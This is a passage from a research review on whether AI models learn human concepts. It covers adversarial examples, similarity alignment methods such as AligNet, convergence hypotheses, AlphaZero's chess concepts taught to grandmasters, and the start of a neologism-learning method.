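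In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) looked for large, obvious changes to an image that leave the network's label correct, whereas the usual attack looks for a small change that makes it wrong. A ResNet-18 still labelled CIFAR-10 images correctly, with almost complete confidence, after they had turned into coloured noise. Adversarial training did not prevent this. In a pilot with only five people, recognition fell from 88% for mildly altered images to 8% for the most heavily altered ones.

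Borji's main measure of similarity between the altered and original textures fell to zero well before the largest alterations, while some edges survived. If the gap between people and networks came from texture bias, a network that relied more on shape should have been better at recognizing the altered images. Borji tried a small vision transformer, a type of network that earlier studies had found to rely more on shape. But on images made with a convolutional network, it kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its normal accuracy than a second convolutional network did.

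This counts against texture bias as the explanation, but not decisively. Borji took the transformer's shape bias from other studies and did not report measuring it in this network. The alterations also badly damaged the edges, whose similarity to the originals was only 0.31 out of 1 at the largest alteration. A second texture measure hardly changed, which Borji attributes to overall colour dominating it. It is clearer that the images retain something the source network can use and other networks mostly cannot. At the largest alteration, the source network recognised all of the images, while the second convolutional network recognised 48.5%.

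### Faint traces of ordinary features

Ilyas and colleagues locate the invisible patterns in the data. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, put at least part of the cause in how the network stores its features. The interference between features in superposition is normally small, but an attacker can make it add up. Suppose the "gibbon" direction has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 100 unrelated features. Raising each of those by 0.1 raises the gibbon reading by

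$$100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

The image would then contain faint traces of 100 things, each of which might be an ordinary human concept. The mixture would look like noise to a person because its parts have nothing in common except how the network stores them. On this account, a network trained on the relabelled images learns about real images because the traces come from features that are themselves useful.

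*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already found that very small networks become easier to attack as they store more features per neuron, but drew only tentative conclusions about how far this explains attacks on real networks. Gorton and Lewis confirmed the effect in networks with 100 features and 20 neurons, and also found that adversarial training reduces superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), from another group, also links attacks to interference between features.

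The evidence from a full-sized classifier is less direct. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately than those of an ordinarily trained one, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign that the adversarially trained networks have less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, but a simpler attack barely changed it. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network, so they cannot say how much of the network's vulnerability to attack comes from superposition.

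Superposition cannot be necessary for adversarial examples, because the classifier that sums 10,000 weak clues stores only one feature and is just as easy to fool. Cammarata's retrained image classifier would be a good test of whether superposition is their main cause. If it is, and the classifier's neurons mix unrelated features as rarely as he reports, the classifier should be unusually hard to fool.

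### Real properties or lens flares

A pattern can predict the label on new photographs without being a property of the things in them. Buckner therefore adds a third category, the artifact, to signal and noise. An artifact is a useful by-product of how a system processes its input. For example, a lens flare shows where the light in a scene comes from, but it is partly a product of the lens. When Buckner lived in Germany, flickering sunlight in one forest reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, although it was not a feature of the forest.

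Other patterns that people cannot see are real features of the world. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. If non-robust features are like these contrasts, networks have found something real that human senses miss. Buckner speculates that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, may owe some of its success to similar patterns spread along the whole protein chain.

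He suggests two ways to tell the cases apart. One is to see whether very different methods find the same pattern, and the other is to intervene. Treating the migraine would remove the aura but leave the forest unchanged. If changing a pattern in a protein reliably produced the fold a scientist wanted, the pattern would probably be real.

Metamers and Borji's images look largely like artifacts of individual networks by the first test, because other networks mostly fail to recognise them. Ilyas and colleagues' features do better, since several architectures learned them and they worked on new photographs. But those photographs came from the same collections as the training images, so a regularity in how people took or processed the pictures would have produced the same results as a property of cats.

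The second test is harder to apply to photographs, where changing a pattern changes the network's answer but not the animal. Buckner also argues that what counts as an artifact depends on the purpose. A faint trace left by a camera could be a good clue for sorting pictures from that camera, but relying on it could be a serious fault in a medical classifier that has to work at another hospital.

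## Comparing networks with human similarity judgments, and training them to agree

A classifier can label every lizard correctly and still represent lizards as more like leaves than like fish. Its labels don't reveal this because they give only the class of each image, not how the classes relate. Researchers therefore also compare which things people and networks treat as similar, and call the degree of agreement representational alignment. This comparison doesn't require a list of words. Several teams have also used people's similarity judgments to retrain networks.

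### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that least resembles the other two. To get a network's answer, researchers take its activations for each picture in one layer, usually near the end, and calculate the dot product for each pair. The pair with the highest dot product counts as the most similar, and the remaining picture is the odd one out.

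Suppose the pictures show a green lizard, a leaf and a fish:

| Pair | Similarity in the network | Odd one out if this pair wins | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and leaf | 0.9 | Fish | 0.48 |
| Lizard and fish | 0.4 | Leaf | 0.29 |
| Leaf and fish | 0.2 | Lizard | 0.24 |

The network's odd one out is the fish. Most people would pick the leaf, because the other two are animals. The last column comes from the softmax formula, which turns the similarities $S$ into probabilities that add up to 1 (apart from rounding):

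$$p(\text{lizard, leaf}) = \frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9} + e^{0.4} + e^{0.2}} = \frac{2.46}{5.17} \approx 0.48$$

The probabilities show that the choice is fairly close. They are also useful for training because they change smoothly with the weights, while the answer stays "fish" until it flips to "leaf".

Real networks make this kind of mistake. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) found that a vision transformer trained on ImageNet represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits that shared their textures, colours or backgrounds.

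Most of the human answers are about pictures from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 everyday objects. Researchers have gathered 4.7 million odd-one-out answers about these objects from 12,340 people. Random guessing would match a person's answer 33% of the time, but no method could reach 100%, because people disagree. Nearly everyone would pick the candelabra as the odd one out when shown it with a cat and a dog, but there is no obvious choice among a knife, a table and a candelabra.

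The team behind the collection measured the disagreement by obtaining 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets. If 15 of 25 people pick the leaf, the best prediction is "leaf", which is right for only 60% of them. Across the 1,000 triplets, the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, was about 67%. A network that scores 50% is about halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

A low score can also come from reading the wrong layer. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that convolutional networks agreed with people best in their final layer, while vision transformers trained on images and text agreed best in their middle layers.

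### What makes image networks agree with people

Better classifiers are not noticeably better at this task. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared a wide range of image networks and found almost no correlation (0.099) between accuracy on ImageNet and agreement with people on THINGS. The number of parameters made no difference either. Scores were similar across architectures trained with the same objective, but varied considerably among ResNet-50s trained with different objectives. Networks trained on images paired with text, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, generally did better.

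The same team tested whether the activations contained the information needed for human-like answers, but with too little weight. They replaced each picture's activations $x$ with $Wx$, where $W$ is a matrix fitted to some of the human answers, and tested the result on pictures they had held back. This linear transformation can strengthen a direction that separates animals from plants and weaken one for greenness, but it can't add a distinction that the layer has lost.

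The transformation improved agreement substantially, and the best networks reached 60–61.5%. Much of the mismatch therefore came from how heavily the networks weighted different features, as it did with texture and shape. A model built directly from human answers reached 64%, although it could handle only the pictures it had been fitted to. The networks trained on images and text scored similarly even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data alone would close the remaining gap. They also found that networks represented food and animals well but sports equipment and royal objects poorly, especially if they had been trained only on ImageNet.

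These networks came from different sources and often differed in several ways. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied only the training objective. Discriminative training teaches a network to predict an image's label. Generative training teaches it which images are likely, so that a photograph gets a higher score than random noise.

A single network can learn both because predicting labels leaves one property of its scores free. Suppose a network gives one image a score of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and gives another image 2 and −2. The gap is 4 in both cases, so softmax assigns "cat" the same probability, 0.98. Generative training can use the overall level of the scores instead:

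$$p(x) \propto \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the score for class $y$. By this formula, the first image is about 20 times as likely as the second.

Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks at 11 settings, from 0 for purely discriminative to 1 for purely generative, and compared them with people on six tests. None was an odd-one-out task. The best setting was always in between, but it varied:

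- It was about 0.3 for using the parts of an image that people consider informative.
- It was about 0.5 to 0.6 for judging small distortions, judging how glossy a surface is, making the same errors on altered photographs, and preferring shape to texture.
- It was about 0.8 for reproducing how people's labels divide on ambiguous images.

The purely generative network was bound to do badly on tests that require naming a category, because it had never learned the labels. Purely discriminative training never came first, which is more informative. A previous study had found that a generative network predicted people's judgments better than a supervised one, but the two had different architectures. On the gloss test, where the architecture was the same, the purely discriminative network instead beat the purely generative one, and an equal mixture beat both.

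Because the best mixture depends on the test, a network can become more human-like in one respect and less so in another. *MAME*, which used people's responses to explore metamers, likewise found that people and networks agreed on high-level image features but differed in low-level processing.

### Language models and the same objects

Researchers can ask a language model about the objects directly. For *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (2025), Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues asked 77 openly available models about 128 objects from THINGS, with questions like "Which item is most similar to a lion: a banjo or a car?" They used 35,000 answers per model to build a map for each model, with objects it treated as similar placed close together. They rotated, scaled and shifted each map to fit one built from human answers, and measured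 how much of the human map's variation it explained.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a good fit. Models with wider layers also fit better. Larger models fit better on average, but total size explained nothing further after the researchers accounted for width and the other factors. Training on images as well as text gave no advantage, and it was associated with a slightly worse fit when the other factors were held constant. This last result is tentative because few of the models were trained on images.

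The effect of instruction tuning may be partly an artifact of the test. A model without it may represent lions and banjos in an ordinary way but answer the question badly, and random answers add noise to the map. Consistent with this, the scores correlated (0.68) with a standard measure of how well models follow instructions. But the researchers did not train models that differed only in this respect, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

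Some results are hard to explain by general ability. GPT-5.4 fitted the human map less well than some open models, even though it scored much higher on a difficult reasoning benchmark. FastText, a far smaller and older system that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, did notably well. Simple patterns in how people use words may therefore contain much of what they know about the similarity of everyday objects.

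The models' maps were closer to people's for furniture and containers than for animals and food. In the 2022 image study, animals and food were among the easier concepts to recover. An overall score for either kind of network therefore doesn't show which concepts it shares with people.

### The same answer for different reasons

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) broke the similarities down into separate properties to find out what produces such a score. They used the 4.7 million human answers for the 1,854 objects, and 20 million answers calculated from the image classifier VGG-16 for 24,102 photographs of the same objects.

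For each set of answers, a program gave every picture a list of numbers, one for each of up to 150 unnamed dimensions. It adjusted the numbers until the dot products between lists predicted the odd-one-out answers. The numbers could not be negative and most had to be close to zero, which favours dimensions that each stand for one recognisable property. After the program removed unneeded dimensions, 68 remained for people and 70 for the network.

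Two lab members then classified the dimensions without knowing which came from people, and a third settled disagreements. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, meaning they described what an object is or what it is for. The network had some semantic dimensions too, such as one for food and one for technology, but far more of its dimensions were visual, such as "round" or "stringy", or mixed, such as "green and organic", which would help to pair the lizard with the leaf.

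Many of the network's dimensions nevertheless looked like familiar concepts. To check this, the researchers made heat maps of the parts of a photograph that raised a dimension's value, generated images that raised it as far as possible, and edited the colour, shape or background of photographs. The results largely agreed with the names people had given the dimensions.

The network's dimensions looked worse when compared with the closest human ones. The animal dimension from the human answers was consistently high for animals, but the network's version was very low for some animals and high for some cages, mesh and natural objects. The network's string dimension also included things that were not like string, perhaps because they were thin and curved. Correlations between matched dimensions reached 0.80, but most were lower.

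The heat maps and generated images had not revealed this because they show what raises a dimension's value. They can confirm that animals raise it, but not show which animals don't or what else raises it just as much. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same problem with scoring neuron descriptions on only the strongest activations.

Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time and measured how much this changed the probability of each odd-one-out answer. In a sizable share of triplets, people and the network gave the same answer but relied on different dimensions. For example, people might group a lizard with a fish because both are animals, while a network groups them because both are shiny. The odd-one-out score counts this as agreement, so a whole layer can score well and still have the same problem as the wolf detector that responds to snow.

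Like VGG-16, four other networks had more visual and mixed dimensions than people did. The difference was smaller for CLIP, which learned from images and text. Some of the difference between networks and people may come from their different tasks. VGG-16 learned to recognise objects, whereas the people compared them, and Mahner and colleagues accept that people may also rely mainly on visual properties when they recognise something.

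### Training networks on synthetic human judgments

If networks give human distinctions too little weight, researchers can train them to give more. The difficulty is that 4.7 million answers about 1,854 pictures cover very little of what a large network can represent. In the 2025 study that found the misplaced lizards, Muttenthaler and colleagues used the human answers to produce a much larger set of artificial ones, called AligNet:

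1. They took SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained on images and text, and fitted a linear transformation to the THINGS answers. This raised its agreement with people from 44% to 62%. The result was the teacher.
2. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the teacher and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar images.
3. They made 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's three probabilities for each. Larger numbers of triplets did not help further.
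4. They trained other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities.

The clusters matter because three photographs chosen at random usually have little in common. Photographs of two lizards and a fire engine, or of two different animals and a chair, show more clearly which things belong together.

The teacher learned from estimates of how people's answers would divide, as well as from the winning answer. A student can therefore learn that one triplet is obvious and another is a toss-up. If $p$ is the teacher's probability for a pair and $q$ the student's, the loss for one triplet is

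$$L = \sum_{\text{pairs}} p \log \frac{p}{q}$$

Suppose the teacher gives 0.2 to lizard and leaf, 0.7 to lizard and fish, and 0.1 to leaf and fish. With the earlier probabilities of 0.48, 0.29 and 0.24, the student's loss is about 0.36. It falls to zero only if all three probabilities match. To preserve what the student already knows, a second term penalises it for moving its weights far from where they started:

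$$\lambda \lVert \theta^* - \theta \rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the original weights, $\theta$ the new ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The team tested the students on Levels, a new set of odd-one-out answers from 473 people. The table gives the range for five vision transformers of the same size that had learned in different ways:

| Triplet | Before | After | One person against the others |
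|---|---|---|---|
| Three different broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three images from one category | 46–63% | 60–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–90% | 93–94% | 89% |

The students improved most on broad categories, where the original networks had been weakest. In the transformer that had misplaced lizards, they moved closer to other animals and further from plants. The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. On the broad triplets, the students' probabilities now tended to be closer together when people took longer to answer. Before the training, there was little or no such relation.

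A network can score above the human figure by always giving the most common answer, so the students' higher scores in two rows don't mean that they are more humanlike than people. Five people answered each triplet. The team compared the network's answer with the majority answer, and each person's answer with the majority of the other four. If four people pick the leaf and one picks the fish, a network that picks the leaf scores 100%, while the people average 80% because the fifth disagrees with the rest.

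The training also improved ordinary classification. Given one labelled example of each class, the students did better than before in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten image collections. They also did better when the training and test images came from different subgroups of a class. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Adversarial training, by contrast, usually lowers accuracy on normal photographs.

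### How much the human answers contribute

A student might improve simply by copying a better network. To check this, the team also trained students on a teacher that had not learned from human answers. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) report the results in the longer preprint of the same study, along with those for a linear transformation applied directly to each original network. Agreement with people on the broad categories was as follows:

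| Network and its original training | Original | Linear transformation only | Copying the teacher without human answers | Full AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, labelled ImageNet photographs | 36% | 41% | 56% | 68% |
| DINOv2, unlabelled images | 57% | 66% | 49% | 69% |
| CapPa, writing captions | 43% | 67% | 54% | 66% |
| SigLIP, matching images with text | 47% | 68% | 52% | 68% |

For ViT-B, 20 of the 32 points came from copying a network that had learned from far more varied data, and the other 12 came from the human answers. For DINOv2, copying the same network made agreement worse, so all of the improvement came from the human answers.

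The results for SigLIP and CapPa are the most relevant to whether their representations are alien. In both, a linear transformation alone did as well as retraining the whole network, so the distinctions people use were already there and needed only more weight. In ViT-B, which was trained only on ImageNet, the transformation helped little. Either the transformed layer had lost those distinctions or it represented them in a form a linear transformation couldn't recover.

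A further experiment supports the value of the human answers. People judged cases in which an AligNet student and a student of the unaligned teacher gave different answers, and every participant agreed more often with the AligNet student. The unaligned teacher's student relied more on superficial features of style.

Training on language does not fully substitute for AligNet's training. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two since-replaced Google models that work with both images and text, did about as well on Levels as the better original image networks, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the AligNet students.

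### What similarity training leaves unchanged

The Max Planck Society wrote in *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* that AligNet makes AI "less of a 'black box'". This is true only in a limited sense. If a network groups things as people do, a person may find it easier to guess how it will treat a new image, but it may be no easier to say what its individual neurons represent.

Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment shows why. Rotating a layer made its neurons much harder to read, but a rotation $Q$ leaves the dot product between the activations $x$ and $y$ of any two images exactly the same:

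$$(Qx)^T(Qy) = x^T Q^T Q\, y = x^T y$$

Every similarity and odd-one-out answer stays the same, so two networks can match people equally well even if most neurons in one have a recognisable meaning and most in the other don't. Training on similarity alone doesn't favour the readable network, unlike training that makes the network predict through a layer of named concepts.

The students also depend on the teacher, because they are not trained directly on human answers. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS was five points below the ceiling, and the 10 million labels included its mistakes. The teacher can also pass on gaps in the human data. On an older set of similarity ratings, AligNet improved agreement about animals and cars, but for fruit, vegetables and furniture it had no clear advantage over the simpler methods or the original networks. The team suspects that THINGS contains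 too few examples of these three categories. Still, on triplets from a single category, every student agreed with people slightly more than the teacher did.

The human answers depend on whom researchers ask and how. The Levels answers came from online volunteers aged 18 to 50 who spoke fluent English. The instructions gave examples of choices based on meaning and on appearance, and allowed either. If participants had been told to consider only appearance, more of them would probably have paired the lizard with the leaf. A gardener and a zoologist might also answer differently, and taking the majority of five answers hides such differences.

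Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that similarity judgments can vary between people and cultures, and that their method ignores how a judgment depends on context. They add that human judgment contains errors and contradictions, so a perfect match may not be desirable. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that a more human-like network can reproduce human biases and overconfidence.

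## Whether more capable models converge on human concepts or go beyond them

AligNet had to adjust networks to bring their similarity judgments closer to people's. Future networks may not need this adjustment if more capable models develop human concepts by themselves. They might do so because those concepts are useful to any learner in this world, or they might find better concepts that people lack. Olah's conjecture predicts that models will converge on human concepts until they reach about human level, then diverge from them.

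### Summaries that any learner might need

The best-known argument for convergence is the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. Wentworth observes that most details of a physical system have no effect far away. The atoms in a gear move in countless ways, but only the gear's angle of rotation affects a gear two places along. A short summary is therefore enough for most predictions. The hypothesis is that many kinds of learner will find roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people already use. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's work, separates this claim from a second one about how to define the summaries mathematically, and the hypothesis could be true even if that definition fails.

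Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when one learner's concept is guaranteed to be recoverable from another's. There is no such guarantee in general, because two models can make identical predictions with different internals, as Bau and colleagues' rotated layer did. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. These could be the detailed states of two distant portions of a gas. Each learner explains the connection between them with a hidden variable, which Wentworth and Lorell call a latent. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

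$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{(mediation)}$$

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \qquad \text{(redundancy)}$$

Temperature meets both, at least approximately. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one portion of the gas by examining the other, and either portion alone is enough to work out the temperature.

If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's must contain it. Each portion reveals the temperature, so the portions share that information, and Bob's latent must contain everything they share because it also satisfies mediation. Only natural latents are guaranteed to be contained in Bob's. Bob could use all of $X_1$ as his latent, since once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ adds nothing more about it. Alice's latent can then be recovered from Bob's only if $X_1$ alone determines it, and the same goes for $X_2$.

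The same proof shows that the guarantee can be weak. If Bob's latent lists the position and speed of every molecule in $X_1$, the temperature is a function of it, but it would be odd to say Bob has the concept of temperature. The two learners have equivalent concepts only if both latents are natural. The theorem also assumes that the learners agree on how to divide up the observations and that they predict them equally well, but a superhuman model may predict much that people can't. Natural latents also don't always exist, and we have to study the world and real learners to find out whether "tree" or "justice" comes close to being one.

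### Do image and language models agree?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive. A photograph and its caption both record the same event, so a network that learns enough from either should end up representing that event.

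To compare an image network with a language model, they used Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The image network's activations determine which pictures are nearest to each picture, and the language model's activations do the same for the captions. If $N^A(i)$ and $N^B(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in the two models, the agreement over $n$ items is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N^A(i) \cap N^B(i)|}{k}$$

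If a picture of a lizard and its caption share three of their ten nearest neighbours, that item scores 0.3. With 1,000 items, unrelated models would average about 0.01.

Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of image networks. Among 78 image networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks also had representations more similar to one another than the weaker ones did. Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. Huh and colleagues also note that learners with different senses may never match completely, because touch, for example, can convey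 an object's shape but not its colour.

In 2026 the debate turned to how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and keep the best score, which gives 144 chances of a lucky match for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks. Gröger and colleagues corrected for these effects by comparing each score with the scores they got after shuffling how the items were paired, much as *Dead Salmons* recommends comparing a network with randomised copies.

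After the correction, the apparent convergence in the overall layout of the representations largely disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. For example, two models may both place a lizard near other lizards, but at different distances from them, and may differ in where they place lizards as a group in relation to leaves. This fits the AligNet results, in which the original networks were weakest at comparing broad categories.

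The correction is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that correcting a maximum taken over layers can remove the overall trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. They also point out that Huh and colleagues claimed a very demanding kind of agreement, but their evidence was neighbour overlap, one of the least demanding kinds.

A comparison that is too permissive is just as much of a problem. If it allows any linear transformation, a network with more neurons than there are test images can usually be made to match any other on those images, whatever either has learned. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore argues that nobody can assess the convergence claim until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences they will ignore. Two models can also agree on one set of inputs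 and differ on another.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret this evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", while accepting that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, warns that some of the agreement may reflect spurious correlations, and that even genuine agreement wouldn't show that the models had found a single underlying reality. Pure chance is an unlikely explanation, because neighbour agreement survived Gröger and colleagues' correction, but the objection about a single underlying reality still holds.

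A simpler reason for caution is that the models all learned from data made by people. People wrote the text, chose what to photograph, put the interesting object in the middle and wrote the captions used in the test. Two models could have similar representations because both have picked up these human choices. One of Huh and colleagues' own results gives some support to this explanation. CLIP networks, which learned from pictures with human-written text, had representations more similar to those of language models than other image networks did, and the similarity fell after further training on ImageNet classification. Huh and colleagues' results are decent evidence about models trained on human data, but weak evidence about learners in general.

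### Which concepts might diverge

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to expect models' concepts to diverge from human ones. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and the one people use may depend on their needs and brains. Some alien concepts may be more useful than human ones. Reality may also be very different from how people picture it, so a model that describes it better will move away from that picture.

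These pressures need not affect every concept equally. The essay predicts that everyday concepts such as "dog" and "chair" will probably remain shared, because even a very capable model may have no better way to tell what people call a dog than to use the features people use. It predicts more divergence in theoretical concepts. People have replaced their concepts of fundamental physics since ancient Greece but kept roughly the same concept of a dog. The essay also predicts new specialised concepts, like those people invent for games.

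The distinction is sensible, but the prediction about dogs is less certain than it seems. Classifiers have recognised dogs very accurately using non-robust features, which are nothing like the features people use. A model can therefore share a category with people but detect it in an alien way. For specialised concepts, games offer a cleaner test, because a program can learn a game without any human examples.

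### What AlphaZero shares with human players

McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero because it had learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They pointed out that earlier networks with human-like concepts had all learned from human-generated data, and that classifiers had even received human categories as labels.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used new and existing computer code to calculate the values of many chess concepts, from whether a player still has both bishops to how safe the king is. For each concept, the study fitted a linear probe, which predicts the concept's value from a weighted sum of one layer's activations, and tested it on new positions. It repeated this for every layer and at many stages of training. For many concepts, the probes did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network, so their later accuracy came from what AlphaZero had learned.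 Accuracy often stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. AlphaZero's evaluations also came to imply relative piece values close to those in chess books.

Finding human chess concepts in AlphaZero is better evidence for convergence than any agreement between language models, because AlphaZero and human players share only the rules of the game. But probes can find only the concepts researchers choose to test, and many of those became no easier to detect after about the tenth of AlphaZero's 20 blocks of layers. When McGrath and colleagues broke up the activations without using a list of concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. The positions also came from human games, where human concepts are most likely to fit.

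AlphaZero showed signs of diverging from humans even on familiar concepts. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, has a formula for threats. AlphaZero's activations matched this formula increasingly well at first, then less well as the program grew stronger. AlphaZero may have moved away from the human concept of a threat, or only from the engine designers' crude version of it.

When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights, it also didn't settle on the same style of play each time. In one famous position from the Ruy Lopez opening, two of the networks gave around 90% of their preference to one reply, and the other two gave nearly as much to another. Human experts consider the replies equally good, so neither preference was a mistake. But networks with the same design and training environment can still develop quite different preferences,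 and the theory of natural abstraction doesn't rule this out where several answers work equally well.

### Finding concepts that are absent from human games

Schut and colleagues went looking for what such probes can't find. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible lines of play. The researchers compared the line it judged best with inferior ones and searched for a direction $v$ in a layer that explained the choice:

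$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and of an inferior one. The method finds the direction $v$ without anyone having to specify the concept, and minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, keeps the direction simple. For plans meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

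They searched two layers near the end of the network, where AlphaZero's own games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games. In one of these layers, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, and those from human games spanned 7,857. The boards themselves were no more varied, so the extra variety came from how the network processed them. The team also concentrated on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, hoping to find concepts it had learned late.

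Many of the resulting directions could be noise, or fit only one position, so the team tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. It improved more when trained on concept positions than on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the improvement wasn't only due to copying a stronger player. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

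A second filter checked for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a direction only if the version built from AlphaZero's games was more accurate however many patterns they used. That removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 directions they started with, about 17 would survive both filters.

The first filter kept only concepts that the earlier network could learn from examples, so the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The novelty filter detects patterns missing from the games people have played, but a grandmaster may have considered a plan without ever playing it.

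### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

The pupils were four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles drawn from three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or explain the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

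| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls had been equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would have been rises about 5% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

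It also isn't clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and that seeing AlphaZero's moves may have prompted the players to look for surprising ideas in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to separate this general effect from learning specific concepts. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero included such a comparison, but the grandmaster study didn't.

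In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so a few moves later White can give up the queen and come out ahead. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the players found the combination new, and one called a related plan "not natural".

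The researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The concept may therefore be closer to an unfamiliar way of combining human concepts than to something wholly foreign. Even so, it is the best evidence so far that a superhuman program contains useful knowledge that the best human players lack but can partly learn.

The grandmasters probably needed their expertise to learn from the chess puzzles. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a few examples are enough to teach someone what an avocado is, because teacher and pupil already share most of the relevant experience. Explaining a horse to people who have never seen a similar animal takes far more than a few examples. A beginner shown the same puzzles would also lack the relevant experience.

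### Giving a language model a new word

Language models offer another way of passing concepts across, because they can talk. Instead of restricting a model to human concepts, people could extend their own vocabulary. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a method for this on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google:

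1. They added an invented word to the model's vocabulary. A language model represents each word it reads by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the new word started with the embedding of an unrelated existing word such as "single".
2. They took 700 questions and added a request for an answer of the kind named by the new word. A stronger model wrote three answers to each question that had the intended property, such as being only one sentence long. These were paired with ordinary answers.
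3. They trained the new embedding, and nothing else in the model, to make the intended answers more probable and the ordinary ones relatively less so.
4. They asked the model what the word meant. It answered 12 questions about it, and another model condensed the replies into a description.
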